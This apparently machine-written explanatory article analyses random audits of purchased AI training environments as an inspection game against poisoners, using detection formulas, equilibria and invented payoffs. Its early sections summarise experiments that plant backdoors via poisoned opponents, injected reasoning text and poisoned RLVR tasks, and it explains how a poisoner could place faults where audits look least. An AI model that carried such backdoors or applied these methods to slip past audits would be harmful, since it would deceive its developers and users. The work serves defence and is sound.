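# Random audits of AI training environments as an inspection game against informed poisoners

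## Training environments, poisoners and random audits

In a random audit of training environments, an AI developer checks a small, randomly chosen share of the tasks from which its model learns by trial and error. Developers buy some of these tasks from outside firms, and a large collection holds more than any team can read closely. Someone who wants to tamper with a model can hide a fault in a few tasks and hope that the auditors check others. Deciding what to audit against such an opponent is a problem for the theory of inspection games, a branch of game theory that began in the 1960s with arms control.

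### Environments and the firms that sell them

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. An *environment* here means the task, or a generator of tasks, together with the program that scores the attempts. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a newsletter article on the trade in environments, gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slides. A supplier builds a working clone of PowerPoint and writes a grading rubric, perhaps with the help of hired consultants and designers, and the model repeatedly makes slide decks inside the clone until they improve. Coding environments can take less work to build because the supplier buys a company's code repositories, which contain old bugs and the engineers' fixes.

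Many scoring programs are *verifiers*, which test something definite, such as whether the final number is right or the code runs correctly. Training on them is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A rubric for slides is less definite than a verifier, but in both cases the score is the only feedback used in training.

Developers buy environments from outside firms because each environment usually teaches one kind of work, and spreadsheets, law and finance each need their own software and experts. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, call environments central to training leading models and cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a nine-person firm that says it sells finance environments to four of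 the top American AI labs. A fault planted at such a firm could reach several developers at once, though this is an inference from the customer list, not a reported event.

### What a poisoner could gain, and the evidence that it works

A *poisoner* is someone who plants a hidden fault in environments so that training teaches the model what the poisoner wants. It could be the supplier, a contractor who writes rubrics for the supplier, or an intruder in the supplier's systems. The obvious goal is a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular cue, the trigger, appears in the input. A model with a backdoor could pass its developer's safety tests, yet anyone who knows the trigger could make it drop its refusals or add a malicious library to a program. A poisoner could also try to make the model worse, but that damage tends to show early.

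The evidence comes from experiments, none of which used environments that a developer had bought for a leading model. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, built an attack called SCAB (for Supply-Chain Backdoor) against programs that learn to play Atari games. The learner practises against a downloaded opponent that the attacker has poisoned. The opponent usually plays to win, but now and then it makes a fixed series of moves. If the learner replies with the moves the attacker wants, the opponent loses on purpose for a while. The learner picks up the habit of replying this way because it earns reward for doing so. The attacker never touches the learner's code or its scores.

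Liu and colleagues corrupted 3% of the training data in this way across twelve combinations of game, learning algorithm and network, and the trigger's success rate ranged from 31.4% to 91.3%. The highest rate was in the game Boxing, with a network that has a memory. The rate never exceeded 67.3% for networks without one. More worrying for a developer, the training statistics looked ordinary, and in one test 128,000 further training steps against clean opponents only reduced the success rate from 83.2% to 69.5%.

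The SCAB experiments used small game-playing networks, not language models, and the poison was in an opponent, whereas in a bought environment it would be in a task or a verifier. But the seller of an environment has more power than the SCAB attacker had, because the seller also writes the scoring program.

The other group of experiments concerns Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method in which a language model writes a group of answers to each question and training strengthens the ones that score above the group's average. In the decentralised version, computers with different owners pool their answers and all train on the pool. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) made one computer in four malicious. It contributed correct answers, which scored well, but inserted a stray slogan into the written reasoning, which the scoring rule did not check. The other computers'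 models learned the slogan along with the arithmetic. The attack could contaminate more than 60% of their answers in as few as 20 rounds, and the figure reached 100% in some runs. Other variants taught models that two and two make five, or to call a code library they did not need.

These models had about 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. A seller of environments also can't use this route, because a developer that trains in the ordinary way has its own model write the answers. But the cause still applies to environments. A single score rewards everything in an answer, including the parts that no rule checks, and whoever writes the rule decides which parts go unchecked.

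Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to that of bought tasks. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, they used 200 poisoned tasks, roughly 2% of the training set, to implant a backdoor in language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and left the verifier untouched. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) does consider a poisoned environment, but a teacher model gathers demonstrations in it and the developer fine-tunes another model on them, so the second model picks up the poison by imitating examples, not from a score.

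### What an audit does

An auditor takes one environment, reads its tasks and scoring program, perhaps looks at a few high-scoring attempts, and checks whether the score rewards anything it should not. This is slow. Monitoring the training logs would take less work, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that logs are enough. In its mathematical model of training with a flawed verifier, even the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The paper's proposed correction requires new correctness labels from audits of some of the responses. The result concerns a simplified form of learning and does not cover sabotage, but a developer would face the same problem if someone planted a fault that made a verifier accept bad answers.

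The value of an audit depends on what the developer does after finding a poisoned environment. If one find is enough for the developer to check the supplier's whole batch or send it back, the relevant measure is the *detection probability*, the chance that the audit identifies at least one poisoned environment in the batch. If the developer discards only the environments it catches and trains on the rest, the relevant measure is the expected number of poisoned environments removed. The two measures can rate the same audit very differently.

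### The chance of catching at least one

Take a batch of N environments, of which r carry poison. The auditor draws n of them at random, so that every possible set of n is equally likely. The *audit rate* is f = n/N. Begin with a perfect auditor. There are C(N, n) possible samples, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and C(N − r, n) of these contain no poisoned environment at all. The detection probability is therefore

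1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n).

Real auditors miss things. Let d be the *identification probability*, the chance that an auditor who inspects a poisoned environment recognises the poison. The number of poisoned environments that land in the sample follows what statisticians call the hypergeometric distribution: it equals k with probability C(r, k) × C(N − r, n − k) / C(N, n). If the auditor's misses are independent of one another, all k go unrecognised with probability (1 − d)^k. Summing over k gives the exact form:

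P(detection) = 1 − Σₖ [C(r, k) × C(N − r, n − k) / C(N, n)] × (1 − d)^k.

A shortcut is easier to think with. Any particular poisoned environment enters the sample with probability f, and the auditor then recognises it with probability d, so it escapes with probability 1 − fd. Treat the r escapes as independent and

P(detection) ≈ 1 − (1 − fd)^r.

The escapes are not quite independent, because a fixed-size sample that already includes one poisoned environment has one fewer place for the others. The shortcut therefore slightly underestimates the chance of detection, which is the safer error for a developer.

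Suppose the batch holds N = 1,000 environments, the developer audits n = 50 of them, and d = 0.8. Then f = 0.05 and fd = 0.04.

| Poisoned environments (r) | Detection probability, exact | Detection probability, shortcut | Expected number removed (f × d × r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.04 |
| 20 | 56.1% | 55.8% | 0.8 |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2 |

When 20 environments are poisoned and finding one triggers a full check, the audit exposes the batch more often than not. If the developer only removes what the audit finds, the same audit leaves more than 19 of the 20 in place on average. A single poisoned environment is hard to catch under either approach, since the developer would have to audit 625 of the 1,000 environments to have an even chance of finding it. Whether so little poison could do any harm is a separate question, though Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware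 AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, cite attacks on pre-training that needed only around 250 poisoned examples regardless of model size.

The formula is ordinary probability theory, and auditors in other fields also use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to a firm's data-protection controls, where an inspector who checks 8 of 20 controls with d = 0.8 has a 32% chance of catching a given faulty one.

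The weak point is d, because its value of 0.8 is an assumption and there seems to be no measurement for faults planted in environments to replace it. The defences that Blagoev and colleagues tried suggest how much d could vary. One check, which tested whether the honest model could plausibly have written each answer, caught 100% of the answers with the slogan but only 21.5% of those with the false sum. A language model acting as judge caught 91.7% and 95.2%, respectively. These checks examined answers rather than environments, but a poisoner who can choose the fault can presumably look for a kind that auditors recognise less often.

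The assumption that detections are independent is also doubtful, because a poisoner may use the same trick in every environment, and an auditor who overlooks it once may overlook it every time. In the extreme case, the auditor either always recognizes the trick or never does. The detection probability for r = 50 then falls from 87% to about 74%, and no amount of sampling could raise it above 80%.

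### Accidents and adversaries

Verifiers can make errors even when nobody has poisoned them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat these errors as noise. A verifier rejects some fraction of correct answers and accepts some fraction of wrong ones, and a developer who has estimated the two rates can correct for them in training. This is a sensible way to handle bugs, and it belongs to quality control. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, exclude quality control from their subject because it involves no strategic adversary, which an inspection game requires.

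The formula above is the same for random faults and for a poisoner, but the randomness comes from the faults in the first case and from the auditor's draw in the second. If faults fall at random, the auditor doesn't need a random sample. The detection probabilities in the table hold even if the auditor reads the first 50 environments in the delivery, or the 50 that are quickest to read. A poisoner who knows that the auditor always reads the first 50 will put the poison in the other 950, so the detection probability is zero. If the auditor draws the sample at random, the table holds wherever the poison is. This is true even if the poisoner knows the *sampling rule*, the procedure that fixes the probability of every possible sample, as long as the draw itself stays secret.

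Accidental bugs also make an audit's findings harder to interpret. A verifier that accepts wrong answers may be the work of a saboteur or a tired contractor, and a careful saboteur would try to make the fault look like the contractor's. A developer that ordered a full check of the batch after every bug would soon be checking everything. The inspection literature calls this the problem of false alarms. The formula counts only the poison that the auditor misses, so it leaves out the harmless environments that the auditor wrongly flags.

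### From test bans to training data

Research on inspection games developed around arms control treaties. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, date its first phase to roughly 1961 to 1968, when researchers studied how to inspect a ban on nuclear tests and paid more attention to the game than to measurement errors. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons then shifted the work towards material accountancy, which checks whether the nuclear material in a plant matches its records, and researchers began to use statistics alongside game theory. After 1985 they also studied treaties on missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons, and the apparent failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea. Accountants, customs officers and ticket inspectors face problems of the same form.

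No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to model audits of training environments as an inspection game, so applying the theory here is an inference from other fields. Some recent work comes close. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a game between a model that answers questions and an auditor that decides when to check, and find that under ordinary conditions both sides must randomise in equilibrium. But the auditor there inspects answers, and the suspect is the model rather than a supplier. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives audit policies for people who misreport to an authority, and *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) studies poisoned data in models that vehicles train jointly.

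The closest work is by Kim and colleagues, who propose treating audits of human feedback data as a security game in which the defender commits to a randomised inspection plan and the attacker observes it before choosing what to corrupt. Their six-page proposal has no worked model and concerns people's ratings of an AI model's answers. They acknowledge that they lack an estimate of how much each corrupted item harms the finished AI model. A model of environment audits would also need this estimate.

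## The basic inspection game between a developer and a poisoner

The detection formula takes the number of poisoned environments as given, so it doesn't address whether anyone would risk planting the poison or whether the developer would find an audit worthwhile. These two decisions depend on each other, because a poisoner gains most when nobody audits, while the developer has the most reason to audit when somebody has planted poison. The simplest inspection game models only these two decisions. Its mathematics is standard, but applying it to training environments is again an inference, and the payoffs in the example below are invented.

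### Why no pair of fixed choices is stable

In the game for a single environment, the developer either audits the environment or trains on it unread, and the poisoner either poisons it or leaves it clean. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. If poison goes undetected, the poisoner gains G and the developer loses H. If the auditor recognises the poison, the poisoner loses L, perhaps through a cancelled contract or a prosecution. The developer still loses K, because it has to check the supplier's other work and find a replacement. An audit costs c, and d is the identification probability, as before.

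Let G = 1, L = 4, d = 0.8, c = 1, H = 120 and K = 20. The two sides' payoffs are on separate scales, so G and c are not comparable even though both equal 1.

| | Poisoner leaves it clean | Poisoner poisons it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does not audit | Developer 0, poisoner 0 | Developer −H = −120, poisoner G = 1 |
| Developer audits | Developer −c = −1, poisoner 0 | Developer −c − dK − (1 − d)H = −41, poisoner (1 − d)G − dL = −3 |

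In every cell of the table, one side can do better by changing its choice. In the top-left cell, the developer doesn't audit and the poisoner doesn't poison. The poisoner can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by poisoning. The developer's best reply is then to audit, which reduces its loss from 120 to 41. If an audit is certain, the poisoner does better to stop, because it gets 0 instead of −3. The developer then does better to stop auditing, since there is no poison to find, and both sides are back in the top-left cell.

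Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, described the same cycle between drivers who may speed and police who may patrol. The cycle requires two conditions. Poisoning must be unprofitable when an audit is certain, so d(G + L) must exceed G, and an audit must be worth its cost when the environment is certainly poisoned, so d(H − K) must exceed c. Both conditions hold here by wide margins, at 4 against 1 and 80 against 1.

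### The mixed equilibrium

If no fixed choice is stable, each side has to randomise. Suppose the developer audits with probability p. Leaving the environment clean gives the poisoner 0, and poisoning it gives G − pd(G + L) on average. The two are equal when

p = G / (d(G + L)).

If the developer audited less than this, the poisoner would always poison; if it audited more, the poisoner never would. Now let q be the probability of poisoning. An audit costs c and saves H − K whenever it finds poison, which happens with probability qd. The developer is therefore indifferent between auditing and not auditing when

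q = c / (d(H − K)).

Neither side can gain by changing only its own probability, so this pair of probabilities is a Nash equilibrium, and the game has no others. In the example, the developer audits with probability 1 / (0.8 × 5) = 25%, and the poisoner poisons with probability 1 / (0.8 × 100) = 1.25%.

The poisoner earns nothing on average from this. The developer loses 1.5 per environment, with 0.25 from auditing, 0.05 from poison it finds and 1.2 from poison it misses. Their combined payoff would be highest with no audits and no poison, but that outcome isn't stable, because the poisoner would gain by poisoning if the developer never audited. *Dynamical inspection game with continuous strategies* (Merlone, Orlando and Dal Forno, 2024) describes the same gap between the equilibrium and the best joint outcome when a principal may inspect and an agent may shirk.

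The 1.25% can describe a population of suppliers and contractors as well as a single saboteur who chooses at random. In the population, about one environment in 80 is poisoned because the people involved have slightly different gains and fears. Tsebelis also reads the equilibrium this way, and argues that it doesn't require very clever players, since people who switch to whatever worked better last time can support the same result.

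Ticket inspection on Munich's public transport provides a rough test of the inspection game. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models it and concludes that the inspector should check passengers with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, which was close to the actual figures for Munich. The model also predicts that fines will just cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half. Avenhaus explains this partly by the fact that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone, so the checks weren't truly random.

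### Why each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs

The audit probability depends on the poisoner's payoffs but not the developer's, because the developer has to audit at a rate that leaves the poisoner indifferent between poisoning and not poisoning. Likewise, the poisoning probability depends on the developer's payoffs because it has to leave the developer indifferent between auditing and not auditing. The identification probability d appears in both formulas because it affects both players' payoffs.

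| Change to the example | Audit probability | Poisoning probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 1.25% |
| Poisoner's loss L rises from 4 to 9 | 12.5% | 1.25% |
| Audit cost c rises from 1 to 2 | 25% | 2.5% |
| Developer's loss H rises from 120 to 220 | 25% | 0.625% |
| Identification probability d falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 50% | 2.5% |

As the second row shows, a harsher penalty halves the number of audits but, surprisingly, doesn't change the amount of poisoning. The developer's average loss also stays at 1.5, because the money it saves on audits equals the extra loss from the poison it now misses. Cheaper audits and better auditors do reduce poisoning.

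Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating an opponent's behaviour as a fixed probability, like the chance of rain. A driver who assumes a fixed chance of meeting a patrol will slow down when fines rise, but the police then have less reason to patrol. As evidence, Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found the research insufficient to confirm that penalties deter crime. This is weak support, because an effect can exist even if studies fail to measure it. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game using findings mainly from British studies and concludes that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all.

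The result also depends on the developer auditing less as soon as the danger falls. If the developer could commit to a sampling rule in advance, it could keep auditing often enough to deter poisoning. The next section covers this case.

### Deterring the poisoner of a whole batch

If one find leads the developer to reject a supplier's whole batch, what matters to the poisoner is the batch's detection probability P. Poisoning yields G with probability 1 − P and −L with probability P, so it has no positive expected value when

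P ≥ G / (G + L).

At equality the poisoner is indifferent, and any higher P makes honesty strictly better. Avenhaus derives the same condition for a state that has signed an arms control treaty. Only the ratio of gain to loss matters, as Avenhaus and Krieger point out, so the developer need not put an absolute value on either. With L = 4, the threshold is 20%. For a single environment, P equals pd, so the condition again gives an audit probability of 25%.

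The table applies the condition to a batch of 1,000 environments with d = 0.8 and G = 1. It assumes that one poisoned environment is worth as much to the poisoner as 20 of them, which favors the poisoner.

| Loss if detected (L) | Detection probability needed | Audits needed if 1 is poisoned | Audits needed if 20 are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 250 | 14 |
| 1 | 50% | 625 | 43 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 1,000 | 96 |
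| 0 | 100% | Impossible | Impossible |

Fourteen audits out of 1,000 is a small number, so a supplier with a valuable contract to lose should be fairly easy to deter from widespread poisoning. But suppliers differ in what they could gain and lose, and a detection probability that deters an established firm may be too low to deter a contractor who is about to leave. Avenhaus and Krieger recall a similar dispute at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Some administrators hoped to set detection probabilities for states with different incentives without estimating those incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett said they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem".

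### Poisoners with nothing to lose

Deterrence fails when L is zero. An intruder whom nobody can identify, or an agent whose government will protect them, loses nothing when the developer finds the poison. The threshold G / (G + L) is then 100%, and no audit with d below 1 can reach that for a single environment. In the two-by-two game, the formula would require an audit probability of 1/0.8, or 125%. Any L below 0.25 in the example also leaves poisoning profitable, even if the developer audits every time.

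The best replies then stop cycling. The poisoner always poisons, and the developer always audits if an audit is worth its cost. In the example, the developer loses 41 per environment, compared with 1.5 against a poisoner it can deter.

A developer doesn't know whether such a person is at work. Suppose it believes that an undeterrable poisoner has tampered with some fraction of its environments, and that nothing it does will change that fraction. Auditing is worthwhile if the fraction exceeds c / (d(H − K)), which is again 1.25%, but is now a threshold for the developer's belief. Tsebelis's comparison with rain holds for this poisoner's decision to attack, but the choice of where to put the poison still responds to the audits.

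Few attacks are free, though. Suppose the poisoner spends k on preparation, such as gaining a contractor's trust or breaking into a server, and loses it whether or not the attack succeeds. The expected payoff is then (1 − P)G − k, so the attack stops being worthwhile when P reaches 1 − k/G. If preparation costs half of what success is worth, a detection probability of 50% is enough. A developer that can't punish poisoners can still make attacks more expensive by vetting contractors or securing the channel through which environments arrive.

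If the poisoner will attack anyway, the developer can only try to raise the detection probability P with the audits it can run, and the poisoner can only try to lower it. The game is therefore zero-sum with P as its payoff, which makes it simpler to solve. Avenhaus and Krieger note that in many applications the gains and losses can be estimated only roughly or not at all. The zero-sum game doesn't require these estimates, so a developer can plan its audits without guessing what a backdoor is worth to a foreign intelligence service.

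The zero-sum game is also useful against poisoners who can be deterred. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, studied an operator who may divert nuclear material over several accounting periods. When the timing of detection doesn't matter, they could split the problem into two games. The first, which is zero-sum, determines how the operator would spread the diversion and which statistical test the inspector should use. The second, which isn't zero-sum, determines how often the operator diverts at all and how often the inspector raises a false alarm. By analogy, a developer could work out its best sample assuming poison is present, and consider the likelihood of an attack later. The analogy is only safe if the developer cares about detection alone. If some poisoned environments do far more damage than others, the payoff has to include that damage.

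### What false alarms change

The game so far assumes that an auditor never mistakes a clean environment for a poisoned one. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter, gives false alarms as a reason to doubt the zero-sum model, because both sides want to avoid them. An honest supplier loses time and reputation, and the developer pays for an investigation that finds nothing.

Let α be the probability that an audit flags a clean environment, and let each false alarm cost the developer F. Auditing is now less attractive, so the poisoner can poison more often before the developer prefers to audit every time. The equilibrium poisoning probability becomes

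q = (c + αF) / (d(H − K) + αF).

With a false-alarm rate of α = 0.1 and a loss to the developer of F = 10 per false alarm, the equilibrium probability of poisoning rises from 1.25% to about 2.5%. Only about one flag in six then points to real poison. If each false alarm also imposes a loss of S on the supplier, honesty becomes less attractive, and the audit probability needed to keep the poisoner indifferent rises to G / (d(G + L) − αS). With S = 2, that probability is 26.3% instead of 25%.

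When c = 0, the formula for q agrees with one that Avenhaus derives for arms control. In that model inspections are free, and a high enough detection probability leads the state to behave legally if there are no false alarms. With false alarms, some violation remains in equilibrium, because an inspector who was sure the state was honest would rather not inspect.

An auditor can also trade one kind of error for the other. For example, flagging every odd-looking verifier raises both d and α. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) therefore base their general model on statistical hypothesis testing, in which a stricter standard of proof means fewer false alarms but more misses. This trade-off complicates the earlier result about penalties, which held d fixed.

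Avenhaus and Zamir give a numerical example with two accounting periods, where an undetected diversion is worth 1 to the operator. Raising the penalty from 0.4 to 6 reduced the probability of diversion from 86% to 41%, but it also let the inspector raise fewer alarms. The false alarm rate fell from 57% to 2%, the chance of missing a diversion rose from 12% to 84%, and the overall probability of an undetected diversion rose from 11% to 35%. These figures come from a game about measurement errors in nuclear accounts and would not carry over to training environments, but the mechanism might if heavy penalties made a developer reluctant to accuse a supplier without strong proof.

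### An early version in machine learning

*Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) applies this kind of reasoning to poisoned training data. The defender discards training examples that lie too far from the centre of the data. The poisoner's false examples do more harm the further out they are, so if the defender fixes the cut-off, the poisoner places them just inside it. The defender can then tighten the filter slightly and remove them all, and the poisoner moves inwards in reply. But a tight filter also discards genuine data, so at some point the defender does better to loosen it again.

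Ou and Samavi say they prove that this game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, but in the proposition itself they call such an equilibrium only "very unlikely". One would exist if the distance at which poison starts to be worthwhile exactly equalled the distance at which further tightening stops helping the defender, which they consider too rare to matter. They also argue that a mixed equilibrium exists, in which the defender picks at random between at least two cut-offs, chosen so that the poisoner gains equally from placing false examples at any of them.

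They tested the idea on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, with a simple classifier and an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. A defender who removed either 5.8% or 15.7% of the data, with nearly equal probability, got 85.6% accuracy. Randomising among three cut-offs gave 86.1%, and adding more made little difference. Both mixtures did better than any fixed filter they tried. However, the test was small and used one dataset, and the attacker aimed only to lower the classifier's accuracy, whereas a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged. The filter also examines every example, so the defender randomises how strict to be, while a developer auditing environments randomises which ones to read.

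The 2026 work of Agarwal and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues, described earlier, applies similar reasoning to audits instead of filters.

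## What a poisoner gains from knowing the audit rule

In the basic game, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. But a supplier that delivers environments for a year will probably learn how often the developer audits and what its auditors tend to read, and an insider could read the sampling rule itself. Suppose the developer assumes that the poisoner knows the rule, publishes it, and binds itself to it, which game theorists call *commitment*. The poisoner then picks its best reply, knowing the rule but not which environments will be drawn for audit. This order of moves makes it a Stackelberg game, which the inspection literature calls inspector leadership when the inspector moves first.

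Publishing a well-chosen rule doesn't hurt the developer if the poisoner will attack anyway, and it can help a great deal if the poisoner can be deterred. Both results are theorems about games in general, and applying them to training environments is an inference. The numbers below continue the invented example.

### A rule that is safe to publish

In the zero-sum game over detection, the developer has 50 audits for the earlier batch of 1,000 environments, one of which is poisoned. If every environment has the same chance of an audit, the developer is guaranteed the 4% chance of detection found earlier, whether or not the poisoner has read the rule.

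A poisoner who chooses the environment at random faces a 4% chance of detection, whichever 50 environments the developer audits. Since the developer can also guarantee at least a 4% chance, 4% is the value of the game. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, establishes that every finite zero-sum game has such a value. An audit rule that guarantees the value does so whatever the poisoner does, even if the poisoner has read the rule.

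Other rules don't provide this protection. Suppose the developer uses 40 of its audits on the 200 longest environments and the other 10 on the remaining 800.

| Sampling rule | Detection probability if the poisoner picks at random | Detection probability if the poisoner reads the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all 1,000 | 4% | 4% |
| 40 audits among the 200 longest, 10 among the rest | 4% | 1% |

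A poisoner who knows the second rule uses one of the shorter environments and cuts the risk of being caught by three quarters. Keeping that rule secret would only restore the 4% chance of detection that the developer could have had with a public rule. The same reasoning applies to a batch with 20 poisoned environments.

Similarly, cryptographers hold that a cipher should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In an audit, the sampling rule corresponds to the cipher and the draw to the key.

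### Why an announcement can deter

In the non-zero-sum game, the poisoner can also decide not to attack. In the basic game, poisoning has an expected payoff of 1 − 4p when the developer audits with probability p. The table shows the outcomes when the developer announces p and keeps to it.

| Announced audit probability | Poisoner's payoff from poisoning | Poisoner's best reply | Developer's expected loss |
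|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | Poison | 120 |
| 10% | 0.6 | Poison | 112.1 |
| 24% | 0.04 | Poison | 101.0 |
| 26% | −0.04 | Leave it clean | 0.26 |
| 50% | −1 | Leave it clean | 0.50 |
| 100% | −3 | Leave it clean | 1.00 |

The developer's loss drops sharply once the audit probability passes 25%. Just above that point, it loses only the cost of the audits, about 0.25 per environment, compared with 1.5 in the equilibrium without commitment. It audits about as often in both cases, so the saving of 1.25 comes entirely from deterring poisoning. The poisoner earns 0 either way, so it gains nothing from learning the rule.

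In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) credits this idea to Michael Maschler, who in 1966 studied an inspector that announces its inspection probabilities. At exactly 25% the poisoner is indifferent, and Maschler assumed that an indifferent party would choose what suits the inspector. He also noted that the inspector doesn't need this assumption, because raising the probability slightly makes compliance strictly better. Von Stengel proves the result for any two-by-two game with the same cycle of preferences, as long as the inspector prefers compliance at the equilibrium probability. The inspector commits to the probability it would have used anyway, the other side complies, and only the inspector's payoff changes.

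The developer would lose less than in equilibrium even if it promised to audit every environment (1 instead of 1.5). Promising never to audit would raise its loss to 120, which illustrates the warning in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) that committing to a fixed choice isn't always a good idea. Committing to the best random rule is safer. The developer could always choose its equilibrium probability, so the best commitment can't leave it worse off than in equilibrium, provided that an indifferent poisoner breaks ties in the developer's favour.

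If the developer commits to an audit rate, a harsher penalty also reduces its loss, which doesn't happen without commitment. When L rises from 4 to 9, a developer that commits needs to audit just over 12.5% of the environments, and its loss falls to about 0.125 because it can audit less without poisoning resuming.

The developer has to know roughly what deters the poisoner, though, because auditing slightly too little leads to a loss of about 100, while auditing slightly too much wastes only a fraction of one audit. If L might be 1 instead of 4, the developer would have to audit 62.5% of the environments to deter the poisoner in either case. In the example, auditing that many is worthwhile if the chance that L is 1 exceeds about 0.4%.

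A poisoner with nothing to lose ignores the announced audit rule, and even a few such poisoners remove most of the benefit of announcing it. Suppose they have poisoned 1% of the environments. In the equilibrium without commitment, other poisoners raise the total to 1.25%, and the developer loses 1.5 per environment, as before. Commitment deters the other poisoners, but 1% of the environments remain poisoned, so the loss falls only to about 1.25. Announcing the rule therefore reduces the loss by 0.25 per environment, a fifth of the reduction when everyone can be deterred.

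### Keeping the promise

Once the poisoner believes the announcement, the audits find no poison. The developer could then save the whole cost of the audits by skipping them, and a manager could cite a year of clean reports as a reason to do so. Von Stengel remarks that an inspector without the power to commit would stop inspecting. A poisoner can foresee this. If it doesn't believe the announcement, the announcement changes nothing and the two sides are back in the equilibrium, where the developer loses 1.5.

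*Inspector Leadership* therefore requires the inspector to announce its strategy both in advance and "in a credible way". Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel, or another random device, that triggers inspections with a probability others can verify. Others could then confirm that the developer selected environments at the promised rate, but not that anyone read them.

A reviewer from outside the audit team could deter the developer from skipping scheduled audits. Suppose the reviewer checks a share s of them and the developer pays a penalty F for each skipped audit the reviewer finds. Skipping an audit saves c, so it stops being worthwhile when sF exceeds c. With c = 1 and a reviewer who checks one audit in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10, which is small next to the loss of 120 from undetected poison. The developer could also pay for the audits in advance. Once it has hired auditors for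 the year, it saves little by leaving them idle, although it might move them to other work.

The developer's promise must also cover the quality of the audits. Deterrence in the example requires pd to exceed 20%, and at p = 26% and d = 0.8 it is 20.8%. If tired auditors skim the code and d falls to 0.4, pd drops to 10.4% and poisoning is worthwhile again, even though the developer has carried out every audit it promised. The developer could measure d by planting known faults in some environments and counting how many the auditors find, and a reviewer could confirm the count. This would measure only how well the auditors recognise faults like the planted ones.

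### A poisoner who sees the rule imperfectly

An announcement helps only if the poisoner reads and believes it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) examines what a defender should do when it can't tell whether the attacker has watched its defences. In these games, the defender has a limited number of guards to protect a set of targets. Guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts an attacker who strikes there. Police at Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshals have used software based on such games.

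"Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games" shows that the defender can usually use the same strategy whether or not the attacker can observe it. If the attacker strikes one target, and a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them, the defender's best strategy against an attacker who observes it is also an equilibrium strategy against one who doesn't. Airport checkpoints meet the condition on guards, but air marshals don't, because they have to fly complete tours. Auditors meet it because they can always leave an environment unread.

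The same conclusion holds in the basic game, which differs a little from these security games because audits cost money and the poisoner may do nothing. If the poisoner hasn't read the rule and poisons 1.25% of the time, as in the equilibrium, a developer that audits 26% of the environments loses 1.5, the same as it would have lost without committing. If the poisoner has read the rule, the developer loses 0.26. So the developer risks nothing by committing, as long as the uninformed poisoner behaves as the equilibrium predicts.

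That assumption is demanding. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that an attacker who observes the defender's strategy needs to know only its own payoffs to choose a reply, while one who can't observe it must also know the defender's payoffs to work out the equilibrium. A poisoner would find it hard to estimate how much a backdoor would harm a developer.

The theorem can also fail when the attacker strikes several targets at once, as someone who poisons a batch would. In one of the paper's examples, the defender has one guard for three targets and the attacker strikes two. The defender loses 11 if the most sensitive target is struck, or 10 if the guard is there. It loses 3 for a strike on either of the others, or nothing if that target is guarded. If the attacker is watching, the defender should guard the sensitive target two thirds of the time, which is just enough to steer both strikes to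 the others and gives an expected loss of 5. If the attacker can't see the guard, guarding the sensitive target deters nothing and reduces the loss by only 1, so in equilibrium the defender leaves it unguarded and has an expected loss of 12.5.

In a comparable environment, poison would do great damage and auditors would rarely recognise it. Auditing such an environment is worthwhile mainly as a deterrent, and an audit can't deter a poisoner who doesn't know about it. The problem doesn't arise when all environments are alike, since equal audit chances are then best whether or not the poisoner knows the rule. It also doesn't arise in the zero-sum detection game, where the best commitment and the equilibrium strategy always coincide.

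A poisoner may also distrust the announcement and estimate the audit rate by counting audits. Suppose a contractor has supplied 20 environments and can tell which ones the developer audited. The contractor poisons the next one if the developer audited four or fewer, because that count suggests a rate below 25%.

| True audit probability | Chance that the contractor counts four or fewer | Developer's expected loss |
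|---|---|---|
| 26% | 37.5% | 37.5 |
| 40% | 5.1% | 4.9 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.97 |
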